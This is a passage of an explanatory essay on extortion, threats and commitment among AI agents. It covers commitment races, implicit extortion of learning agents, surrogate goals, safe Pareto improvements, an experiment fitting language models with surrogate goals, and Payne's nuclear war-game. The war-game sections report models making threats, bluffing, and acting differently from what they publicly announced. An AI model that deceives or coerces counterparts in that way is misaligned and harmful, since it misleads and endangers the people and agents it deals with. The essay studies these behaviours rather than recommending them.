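Language models can already read short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time.

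A threat can work even if the target sometimes misreads the extortionist's code. Suppose half of all extortionists are committed, half are bluffing, and the target can tell which is which 88 per cent of the time. If the code looks committed, the chance of harm after refusal is 88 per cent, and the target pays. If it looks like a bluff, the chance is 12 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent threshold, and the target refuses. Committed extortionists therefore carry out their threats 12 per cent of the time, and only because the target misread their code.

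### Enforcement by contract

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when certain conditions are met, and neither party can stop it. Sun, Crapis and colleagues, in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, report that cryptographic commitment devices already coordinate software agents with millions to billions of dollars at stake. They also warn that existing mechanisms have weaknesses, including a lack of privacy and manipulation by users or mediators.

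*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a contract could help an extortionist. The Ethereum cryptocurrency relies on "validators", who put down a deposit and lose some of it if they appear to cheat. In the model, a criminal who has gained partial control of a validator threatens to trigger this penalty. The victim puts the ransom into a smart contract, which pays the criminal if the validator leaves the network without a penalty and otherwise refunds the victim.

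The contract solves the problem ransomware gangs have with stolen data, because the victim no longer has to trust the criminal to keep a promise. A victim will pay at most the penalty minus the cost of raising the money, which is 48 if the penalty is 50 and the cost is 2.

But the contract doesn't make the threat itself credible. In the model, the criminal still decides whether to trigger the penalty after a refusal. If triggering it costs even a little, the threat fails as it did in the one-off game. Bhudia and colleagues think the threat would be credible in practice, because the network rewards whoever reports a cheating validator and the criminal might collect that reward. The criminal can't be sure of being the first to report, though, so the threat is credible only if the expected reward exceeds the cost.

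Contracts may generally work better for promises than for threats. The essay on AI commitments notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. And checking a complicated commitment often takes effort from both sides, while a target has little reason to help an extortionist prove that a threat is real. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because a target can understand them at a glance.

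### Copies, tempers and owners

Software can be copied, so many agents may share one reputation. Suppose twenty unrelated extortionists each approach one target, and each target believes there is a 1 per cent chance that its extortionist always punishes refusal. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single target pays only if that probability is above 20 per cent, so all twenty refuse. If the extortionists are copies of one agent, and each copy cares about what the others collect, the twenty encounters become rounds of one game. The first eighteen targets then pay, as they would if they faced a single extortionist.

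This works only if targets know that the agents are copies and can see what happened to earlier targets. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that agents may often know little about each other beyond their shared model family. If the copies approach a thousand targets in the same second, no target has seen a punishment, and the reputation can't build up until the next round.

Targets can be copied too. An extortionist who sees one copy give in can expect the rest to do the same. If one copy refuses because its code is fixed, punishing it won't persuade the others, so the extortionist loses the usual reason to make an example of it.

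An agent without the anger in Dufwenberg and colleagues' model would not punish a refusal that nobody else will ever hear of. But its designer can program it to punish anyway, and the victim's pleading won't stop it. People may also be better than AI systems at judging one another's resolve. The essay on AI commitments points out that humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to social life, while AI systems trained in different ways may find it much harder to judge each other.

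The biggest weakness of a software agent's commitment may be that its owner can override it. Harrenstein and colleagues note that an agent nobody can reprogram on the fly is committed to its instructions. If its owner can reprogram it, the situation is the same as in the one-off game, because the owner can save 5 by stopping the agent after a refusal. A target who has read the agent's code therefore also needs to know whether the owner can step in before the agent acts. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, players could rewrite their programs after every round, so each commitment lasted only one round.

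Retraining can also give an extortionist a reason to punish a target whose code is fixed. The refusing agent won't change its own behaviour, but its owner may see the damage and retrain it to pay, and the owners of similar agents may do the same.

### What the extortionist still doesn't know

A target that reads the extortionist's code learns what will happen if it refuses, but the extortionist may still not know how much the target would lose if punished. In the earlier example, where half of the targets would lose 20 and half would lose 50, the extortionist did best by demanding 50 and punishing the half that refused. A verifiable commitment doesn't change this, because the example already assumed that every target was certain it would be punished for refusing.

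Extortionists would not need to carry out their threats if targets could prove how much they had to lose, perhaps by revealing their code or accounts. But a target with only 20 to lose gains nothing by proving it, since the extortionist would then demand 20, and paying that is as bad as suffering the harm. The extortionist keeps the whole benefit of the disclosure unless targets who disclose get a discount.

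Opening the accounts could also show the extortionist how to do more damage. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the brink of war. The first offers to split a disputed territory but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess the place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once it knows, it will attack. A strong second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the first country thinks strength is unlikely enough, it offers less than a strong country would accept and they fight.

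In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a device that reveals its secrets only if the other side's device is committed to doing the same and to keeping the agreed bargain. A player who submits any other device learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as under that punishment, including outcomes with no war. A target could similarly reveal its losses only to an extortionist whose program couldn't use the information to raise the demand or find a more damaging threat.

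The theorem shows that such bargains can be equilibria, but it does not show that agents will find them. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the necessary abilities and present their result as an upper limit on cooperation. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both sides have reason to hurry, and they may commit before either sees what the other has done. The table shows the outcomes in the running example, with the extortionist's payoff first. A target that hasn't committed pays if it learns that the extortionist has committed.

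| | Target has not committed | Target has committed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist has committed to execute | 10, −10 | −5, −50 |
| Extortionist has not committed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An extortionist who can't yet see the target's program gains on average by committing to a threat if there is less than a two-thirds chance that the target has already committed to refusing. If that chance is one half, the extortionist gains 2.5 on average by committing, and half of the encounters end in harm. This can happen even when both sides have perfectly readable code, because each reads the other's only after committing.

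In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this danger applies to any agent that chooses its actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments they know about, so each wants to commit before it learns of the other's. Committing earlier isn't enough, because a commitment made on Monday doesn't influence an agent that commits on Tuesday without knowing about it.

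Kokotajlo describes two advanced AIs that each commit, early on, to resisting and heavily punishing bullies. They use slightly different mathematical rules for what counts as a fair share, so a request that one considers reasonable looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war, even though neither set out to extort anybody.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early works against careful thought, so an agent may bind itself before it is wise enough to do so safely. Another objection is that people seldom get into such disasters. Kokotajlo answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might only have to alter its code. Powerful AIs might also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo holds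 these claims only weakly and presents them as a possibility worth investigating.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence, proposed that each agent avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still made the much weaker claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

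Another possible remedy is a waiting period in which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. In the running example, an extortionist who discovered REFUSER during that time would withdraw and save 5. But both sides would have to accept the waiting period, and an agent that found a way to bind itself sooner would gain an advantage over one that waited.

### Teaching an agent to pay

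An agent that learns by trial and error can be extorted without ever receiving a threat. The extortionist inflicts harm whenever the agent fails to pay, until the agent learns that not paying leads to bad results. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls this "implicit extortion".

In the running example, a learning agent loses 10 if it pays and 50 if it doesn't, so it should come to prefer paying. Many learning agents occasionally try other actions in case one works better. If this one withholds payment 10 per cent of the time, over ten rounds the extortionist on average collects 90 and spends 5 on punishment.

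The extortionist loses more than it gains in the early rounds. If an agent at first pays only one time in ten, the extortionist collects 10 over ten rounds but spends 45 punishing the nine refusals. If the agent takes 100 rounds to learn to pay, the extortionist loses 350 and needs about 42 more rounds to recover it. A patient extortionist might accept this loss, or might start by rewarding payment and switch to punishment once paying has become a habit.

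Unlike the targets in most reputation models, this agent does not at first expect to be punished for refusing, and it learns to comply by being punished. The punishments continue after it has learned this, because it still sometimes refuses as an experiment. Reading the extortionist's code would help only an agent that knew there was an extortionist.

Extortion can be hard to recognise. Suppose a company's software agent finds that customers complain whenever it changes a product. A rival may be organising the complaints, or customers may really dislike the changes, and the agent's data could look the same in both cases. An agent that can't tell the difference may learn to stop changing the product, even if it was programmed never to give in to extortion.

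Christiano thinks that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which repeat whatever earned them a high score, are especially vulnerable to extortion. Paying can attract more extortionists, but they may arrive so much later that the agent never connects them with its earlier payments. People have some protection because they tend to resent manipulation and hit back when they notice it, as many of the students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment did against the extortionate programs.

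## Committing to refuse, and making carried-out threats harmless

An agent that has learned to pay attracts more demands, as does any target known for giving in. A target can try to avoid this with a refusal policy, which is a commitment, announced or built in, not to pay or to pay only with limited probability. The American no-concessions policy is one attempt. An extortionist who reads REFUSER's code before committing leaves it alone, whereas PAYER's owner loses 10 to every extortionist.

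Defenders of refusal point out that if a policy of refusing deters threats, the target never suffers the harm it was willing to accept. They have difficulty explaining why a target should still refuse when someone makes a threat anyway.

### Why decision theorists disagree about paying

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up causal decision theory, the standard account among economists, with the slogan "Choose the action with the best causal effect." Suppose the extortionist has already committed to the threat and made the demand. Nothing the target does now can undo that commitment, so paying means losing 10 and refusing means losing 50. A target who follows causal decision theory should therefore pay, and an extortionist who knows that the target reasons this way has good reason to commit.

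In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that the agent instead ask what would follow from each answer its decision procedure could give, counting everything that depends on that answer, including an extortionist's prediction. If the answer is "refuse", an accurate extortionist foresees it and never makes the threat, so the target loses nothing. If the answer is "pay", the target loses 10. In the version they prefer, as in the closely related updateless decision theory, the agent compares policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. It picks the best policy and keeps to it even after learning that a threat has arrived.

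In one example, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless the target sends $1,000. Publication would cost each side $1 million. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running, so they start it only if they predict that the target will pay. A causal decision theorist pays, while a functional decision theorist refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would not have started the program against the latter.

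Predictors make mistakes, though, and a refuser who is threatened by mistake suffers the full harm. If the blackmailer is wrong with probability *e*, a refuser loses 1,000,000*e* on average and a payer loses 1,000(1 − *e*), so refusing is better only if *e* is below about 0.1 per cent. In the running example, the harm is only five times the demand, so refusing is better if *e* is below one in six.

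The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his report. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that someone already facing blackmail can't choose not to be facing it. Being the sort of person who refuses may well be an advantage, but on his view that doesn't make refusing the right choice once the blackmail letter has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of objection that agents who make the locally better choice keep finding themselves in the worse situation.

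The dispute matters less for someone designing a software agent. The designer chooses the code before any extortionist has read it, so the choice affects what the extortionist does later, and even a causal decision theorist would install REFUSER. Both camps also need the extortionist's decision to depend on what the target would do. A kidnapper who picks victims by their cars, for example, isn't predicting how they would decide. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet has a satisfactory way of determining what depends on a procedure's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

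### Paying one time in three

A target doesn't have to refuse every time to make threats unprofitable. If it pays with probability *q*, the extortionist gains 10 with probability *q* and otherwise loses 5 by executing the threat. The average gain is

10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5,

which is zero or less when *q* is at most 1/3. In general, the limit is the cost of execution divided by the sum of the cost and the demand. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes the same trade-off through the ratio of what an extortionist can gain to what the extortionist can lose. That ratio is 2 here, and for a ratio *r* the limit is 1/(1 + *r*).

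Samin recommends a policy of this kind in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* and credits the underlying idea to Yudkowsky. The idea comes from a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept or reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing if rejected. A player who considers $5 fair can accept an offer of $4 slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5 and would do better by offering an even split.

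Applied to extortion, the rule gives a schedule in which the chance of payment falls as the demand rises.

| Demand | Highest chance of paying that leaves no profit | Target's average loss if threatened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 50% | 27.5 |
| 10 | 33% | 36.7 |
| 45 | 10% | 49.5 |

The extortionist breaks even at every demand in the table, so asking for less doesn't help. The target can make every threat a small loss for the extortionist by paying slightly less often than the table allows. The last column shows how much better the target does than REFUSER, who would lose 50 each time.

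The benefit is modest here because carrying out the threat does the extortionist little harm, but it is much larger when both sides would suffer badly. In Samin's version of chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who makes the other swerve gains 5, and a fair arrangement would give each of them 2. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave the first worse off, on average, than under the fair arrangement.

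The target has to know what carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist. If the true cost is 1 rather than 5, the target can pay a demand of 10 at most 9 per cent of the time without making extortion profitable, and paying a third of the time gives the extortionist an average profit of 2.67. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to pay at all. The same advice applies to the target of a ransomware gang already inside the network, because the gang loses nothing by keeping the key.

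It is also hard for a target to prove that it follows this policy. An extortionist who receives one payment can't tell whether the target always pays or pays only a third of the time. Once a threat has arrived, the target would rather pay for certain and lose 10 than randomise and lose 36.7 on average, so it needs to commit to randomising. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) suggest using cryptographic coin flips or public sources of randomness so that others can check afterwards whether such a promise was kept.

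### What an audience does to the rule

The limit of one third assumes that executing the threat gains the extortionist nothing. As Armstrong's analysis of audiences made clear, an extortionist with other targets may punish one to convince the rest. Let *v* be what execution earns elsewhere through reputation. The average gain from threatening this target becomes

10*q* + (1 − *q*)(*v* − 5).

If *v* is 3, the highest safe chance of paying drops from 1/3 to 1/6, and if *v* is 5, it drops to zero. Above 5, the extortionist profits whatever *q* is, so this target alone can't make the threat unprofitable, even by always refusing. If *v* is 10, the extortionist makes 5 by threatening REFUSER and 10 by threatening PAYER.

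Refusing still helps in that case if the extortionist can threaten only a few targets, because targets who pay are worth more to the extortionist than those who refuse. Once *v* passes 15, a refusal is worth more than a payment, and this advantage disappears.

Carrying out a threat can also damage the extortionist's reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that members of a mafia may win respect by going through with threats, but that such signals probably hurt the threatener in most cases. If punishing a target turns potential allies away and lowers the extortionist's payoff by another 5, *v* is −5 and the target can safely pay half the time.

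When many targets commit to refusing, *v* falls, because punishment can frighten fewer people into paying. Suppose there are twenty targets, and that seeing one of them punished makes each of the others who has no refusal policy 10 percentage points more likely to pay 10. Each of these onlookers adds 1 to *v*. If only one target has committed to refusing, there are nineteen onlookers, so *v* is 19 and the extortionist gains 14 by punishing. Once fourteen of the other nineteen have also committed, *v* is 5 and the extortionist gains nothing by punishing. Until then, each new refuser risks losing 50 for a benefit that goes largely to others, which is the problem Palermo's shopkeepers had to solve.

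Functional decision theory has an answer when the targets think alike. If fifteen of the twenty use the same decision procedure, one target's decision to refuse is in effect a decision for all fifteen, and it brings *v* down to 5. This might apply to copies of one AI model, but not to shopkeepers who reason in different ways. An extortionist might also punish early refusers to stop the policy from spreading.

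A functional decision theorist who is alone in front of a large audience should probably pay. The extortionist gains from making the threat regardless of the target's policy, so refusing doesn't prevent the threat and only raises the loss from 10 to 50. More generally, as a comment on Samin's essay points out, updateless and functional decision theorists step out of the way of a boulder like anyone else if it would roll down the hill whatever they had decided.

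Extortionists can exploit this by trying to look like boulders, either by committing before they learn anything about the target, as in a commitment race, or by never looking at the target's policy. Either approach is profitable as long as more than a third of targets pay. Samin proposes that targets pay with the same limited probability however the threat came about, so that blind commitment earns nothing. This works if most targets do it, but a single target who follows the rule among people who always pay will meet many blind extortionists and lose 36.7 to each.

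### Giving the extortionist something harmless to threaten

Whenever a refusal policy fails to prevent a threat, the target suffers the threatened harm. A surrogate goal is meant to remove that harm. It is an added goal that leads others to threaten something harmless to the target's owner instead. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

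Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears death threats from Bob. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob knows this, he can demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice might still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

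Burning money is a simpler surrogate. In the running example, the extortionist would spend 5 on doing harm, so the target's owner could build an agent that reacts to "pay me or I'll burn 5 of my own money" exactly as it reacts to the threat of harm.

| Outcome | Extortionist | Target's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | +10 | −10 |
| Agent refuses, extortionist does the harm | −5 | −50 |
| Agent refuses, extortionist burns 5 | −5 | 0 |

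If the agent refuses one demand in five, the extortionist makes 7 on average whether the threat is to do the harm or to burn money. Switching to the threat to burn money cuts the owner's average loss from 18 to 8. The extortionist can still prove resolve, because burning money in public costs as much as doing the harm. So a surrogate goal, unlike a refusal policy, might still work when others are watching. But it doesn't stop extortion, and the owner still loses 8 on average.

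### What the extortionist has to believe

The scheme depends above all on credibility. If Bob thinks Alice's interest in platinum is a trick, he will threaten her life as before. Baumann notes that this leaves Alice no worse off than if she had never changed her goals. But once she has changed them, she would like to keep the new goal secret, because advertising it invites threats against it. So it is easier to announce the change before making it. An AI system could have the surrogate goal from the start, and an extortionist might be able to confirm this by running a faithful simulation of it.

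The surrogate threat must also be about as attractive to the extortionist as the real one, which Baumann calls being "threatener-neutral". If the surrogate is less attractive, the extortionist will keep threatening real harm, and may punish the target for trying to redirect the threat. If it is more attractive, perhaps because death threats are illegal and making spheres is not, extortion becomes more common.

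The balance is hard to get right because the extortionist knows things that the target doesn't. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this private information as one of two main obstacles. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models an extortionist who privately knows what it would lose, in reputation or through third parties' reactions, by executing each threat. Suppose that executing either threat has a base cost of 5. Harming the target earns the extortionist 2 in reputation, but burning money, the surrogate threat, earns only 1 because onlookers find it less frightening. The net cost is then 3 for the real threat and 4 for the surrogate, so the extortionist prefers to harm the target.

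The target can make a surrogate threat more attractive to the extortionist than a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes an agent that gives in equally often to a real threat and to a surrogate that the extortionist would lose somewhat less by carrying out. In this example, the extortionist would prefer the surrogate if it meant burning anything less than 4. Making the difference larger than necessary makes threatening the agent more profitable.

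An owner with a surrogate goal in place may be tempted to tell the agent to refuse everything, since refusal no longer seems to hurt. But the extortionist would then lose 5 on every surrogate threat and go back to real ones. The center's agenda therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which the agent bargains exactly as it would have if the other side had ignored the surrogate. The agent has to treat the burning of 5 as a loss of 50, and its owner must not interfere.

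The order of commitments may also matter. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any policy of refusal, so that punishment for that policy already falls on the surrogate. Developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. The center gives the example of a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal.

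A surrogate goal can cause trouble even when nobody is making threats. For example, an agent that hates burning money might campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. Baumann gives his sphere an unusual diameter so that it never comes up by chance. He also suggests a goal that becomes active only when somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which he considers quite difficult. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could act as if it cared about the sphere if that were the best policy.

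### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this is certain no matter how the parties would have played the original game.

In one example, two countries dispute an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. Both commissions would raise an army, because a country without one is open to invasion.

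| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two parliaments could agree to send no armies, but tell their commissions to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each side. The commissions would face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. When their demands clash, the result is now a harmless quarrel that leaves each country with 1, instead of a war. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, war breaks out one time in sixteen without the agreement, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds to see that the agreement can't leave either country worse off.

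The proof assumes that commissions never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and the scale of the payoffs. Each parliament's instruction must also apply only if the other parliament gives the same one, since a country that disarmed alone would be at the other's mercy. In some other games, one side can make a safe improvement by itself, as a target with a surrogate goal tries to do.

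Checking that a commission follows its altered instructions requires a good view of how it makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for commitments that outsiders can check by watching what happens, so that courts or reputation could enforce them. One method is a "token game", in which the parties first agree what they will do for each combination of choices, then write their choices on paper.

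Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a version of chicken in which two drivers who both dare lose 9 each. The drivers make an agreement that if both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of the crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve and gain 3 each. Each driver then loses 2 on average instead of 9. The agreement also uses payments between the drivers to improve the other outcomes by matching amounts, so the incentives stay the same. The crash becomes less likely but remains possible.

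The same paper suggests that the parties sell an outsider the right to receive any money they would otherwise destroy. If the extortionist in the running example would burn 5 one time in five, that right is worth 1, and the two sides could share the price in advance. The sale must not affect how they bargain, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld would keep the price hidden in escrow until the game is over.

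In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player, payments greatly increased how often token games offered a safe improvement. But payments also let the players shift gains from one to the other, which tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use. If the players insist on different improvements, they are in a bargaining dispute again.

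DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that read each other. The programs make their usual demands and, if these clash, switch to an outcome better for both. According to the center's agenda, each side would choose such a program for itself under certain assumptions. These include that the programs can verify how each would have behaved against other opponents, and that an agent doesn't expect harsher treatment from those who reject the scheme. An extortionist who punishes people for adopting protective policies would violate the second assumption.

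### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues describe what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wanted a language model to respond to threats of burning money as it responds to ordinary threats.

They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also included a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

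Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired answers. The third used three separate conversations, in which the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to the rewritten version with no mention of money-burning in the conversation. The fourth was the same as the third, except that a fine-tuned model did the rewriting.

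For each scenario, they asked the model for 20 decisions and estimated how often it gave in. The main measure was the squared difference between how often the altered model gave in to the surrogate threat and how often the original model gave in to the ordinary one. It would be zero for a perfect surrogate goal, and 0.01 if the two rates were 50 and 60 per cent.

Fine-tuning came closest to zero, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. The narrow gap between fine-tuning and the three-step method doesn't mean much, because only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced answers for just 55 of its 101 scenarios.

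The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In another 1,216 scenarios, nobody had made a threat, but the model could prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on such tests.

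The experiment's prompts partly shaped the models' starting behaviour. Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to imitate, so Oesterheld and colleagues wrote prompts that produced more varied responses. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the prompt told them not to.

The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Newer models follow complicated instructions much better, so the simple prompt might now work well, but these results can't show whether it would.

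The experiment tested whether an agent can treat two kinds of threat alike, as a surrogate goal requires. It included no extortionists, so it did not test whether one would believe that the agent does this and choose to burn money instead of doing harm. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. The three-step method may be easier to make credible than fine-tuning, because an extortionist could read the short program that links the steps but not the changes that fine-tuning makes inside the model.

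## Experiments in which AI agents threaten

Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models only as targets of threats. In other recent experiments, models threatened each other or people. Some models threaten readily, even when nobody has told them to, but there is very little evidence about what they do after a target refuses.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence comes from a war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

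Each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then publicly stated what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from its statement. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's statement or action until the next turn.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see. A full conventional assault was 80, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Whichever side chose the higher option gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

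| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the statement (within 50 points) | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the statement | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the statement | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its recent statements "highly credible" | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its longer-term resolve "highly credible" | 46% | 51% | 26% |

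Some of the mismatches were accidents. Any nuclear move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move learned that the escalation was unintended. Accidents affected about 7 per cent of all moves, and at least one of the actions Payne lists resulted from an accident rather than the model's choice.

Claude's behaviour changed sharply at 200 points, which its average doesn't show. When it chose an action below 200 points, it had announced roughly that action 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500 points, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see its last five statements and actions but didn't adapt. They would have done better to treat its statements as the least it would do.

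### What followed a conditional threat

Payne also counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent) and held steady or escalated after the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the overall figure mostly reflects responses to that one model. Claude made 34, and opponents de-escalated after 29 per cent of those.

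It is hard to tell from this whether the threats had any effect, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, nearly the same rate. De-escalation also meant only using less force. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture, and no model chose one in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

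Payne also does not report how often a model carried out a conditional threat after its opponent did what the threat was meant to deter, which is the most important figure for judging whether models execute their threats. The match rates in the table compare what a model said it would do in a turn with what it did in that same turn. Payne does say that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back up its conditional threats. In one game it promised "appropriate measures" if Claude used nuclear weapons, but went no further than nuclear signalling when Claude was already using them. However, it would be difficult to score whether a model had carried out such a vague threat.

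### A reputation for bluffing

GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200 in those games, and opponents rated its resolve highly credible 67 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent.

Opponents that had learned to ignore GPT-5.2's threats badly misjudged what it would do next. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint against Gemini for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 Gemini cited this pattern of empty statements, decided that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to victory on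 turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned it. GPT-5.2 wrote that it launched the strikes on turn 19 because it was losing and expected Gemini to launch a larger nuclear attack. That sounds more like desperation than a trap, although the result for Gemini was the same. In Kreps and Wilson's model, one unpunished refusal permanently ruins a reputation. But Gemini and Claude had watched GPT-5.2 back down when it could safely wait, which was poor evidence of what it would do when waiting meant defeat.

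These last-minute strikes also conflict with Selten's argument that an extortionist has the least reason to punish at the end. But in Payne's game, attacking could win territory and even the whole game, so GPT-5.2 had a reason to attack that was unrelated to making later threats believable.

Accidents caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars, and Gemini deliberately chose the other. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* uses this two-to-one count as a mock headline to question coverage of the study.

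### Why believing a threat can speed up escalation

When two copies of Claude played each other, each rated the other as highly credible. They reached the nuclear options by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Payne concludes that this credibility accelerated the conflict, because each side was confident that the other would escalate and so escalated too. On turn 5, one copy recognised the dangerous spiral but reasoned that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked, and it chose multiple nuclear strikes.

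The scoring rules help explain this. An extortionist's target can avoid the harm by paying, but in Payne's game, a model that expects its opponent to choose 350 has a reason to choose something higher, because the higher action gains territory. The rules also reward using nuclear weapons over talking about them, since a threat to destroy cities counts for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side has used a nuclear weapon.

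The evidence that credibility itself was the cause is weak, since it comes from three games, each in a different scenario. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, yet they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, reached the nuclear options on turn 1. The outcome seems to depend on what each side believes the other is willing to do. In the games without deadlines, opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to show restraint and took advantage of it.

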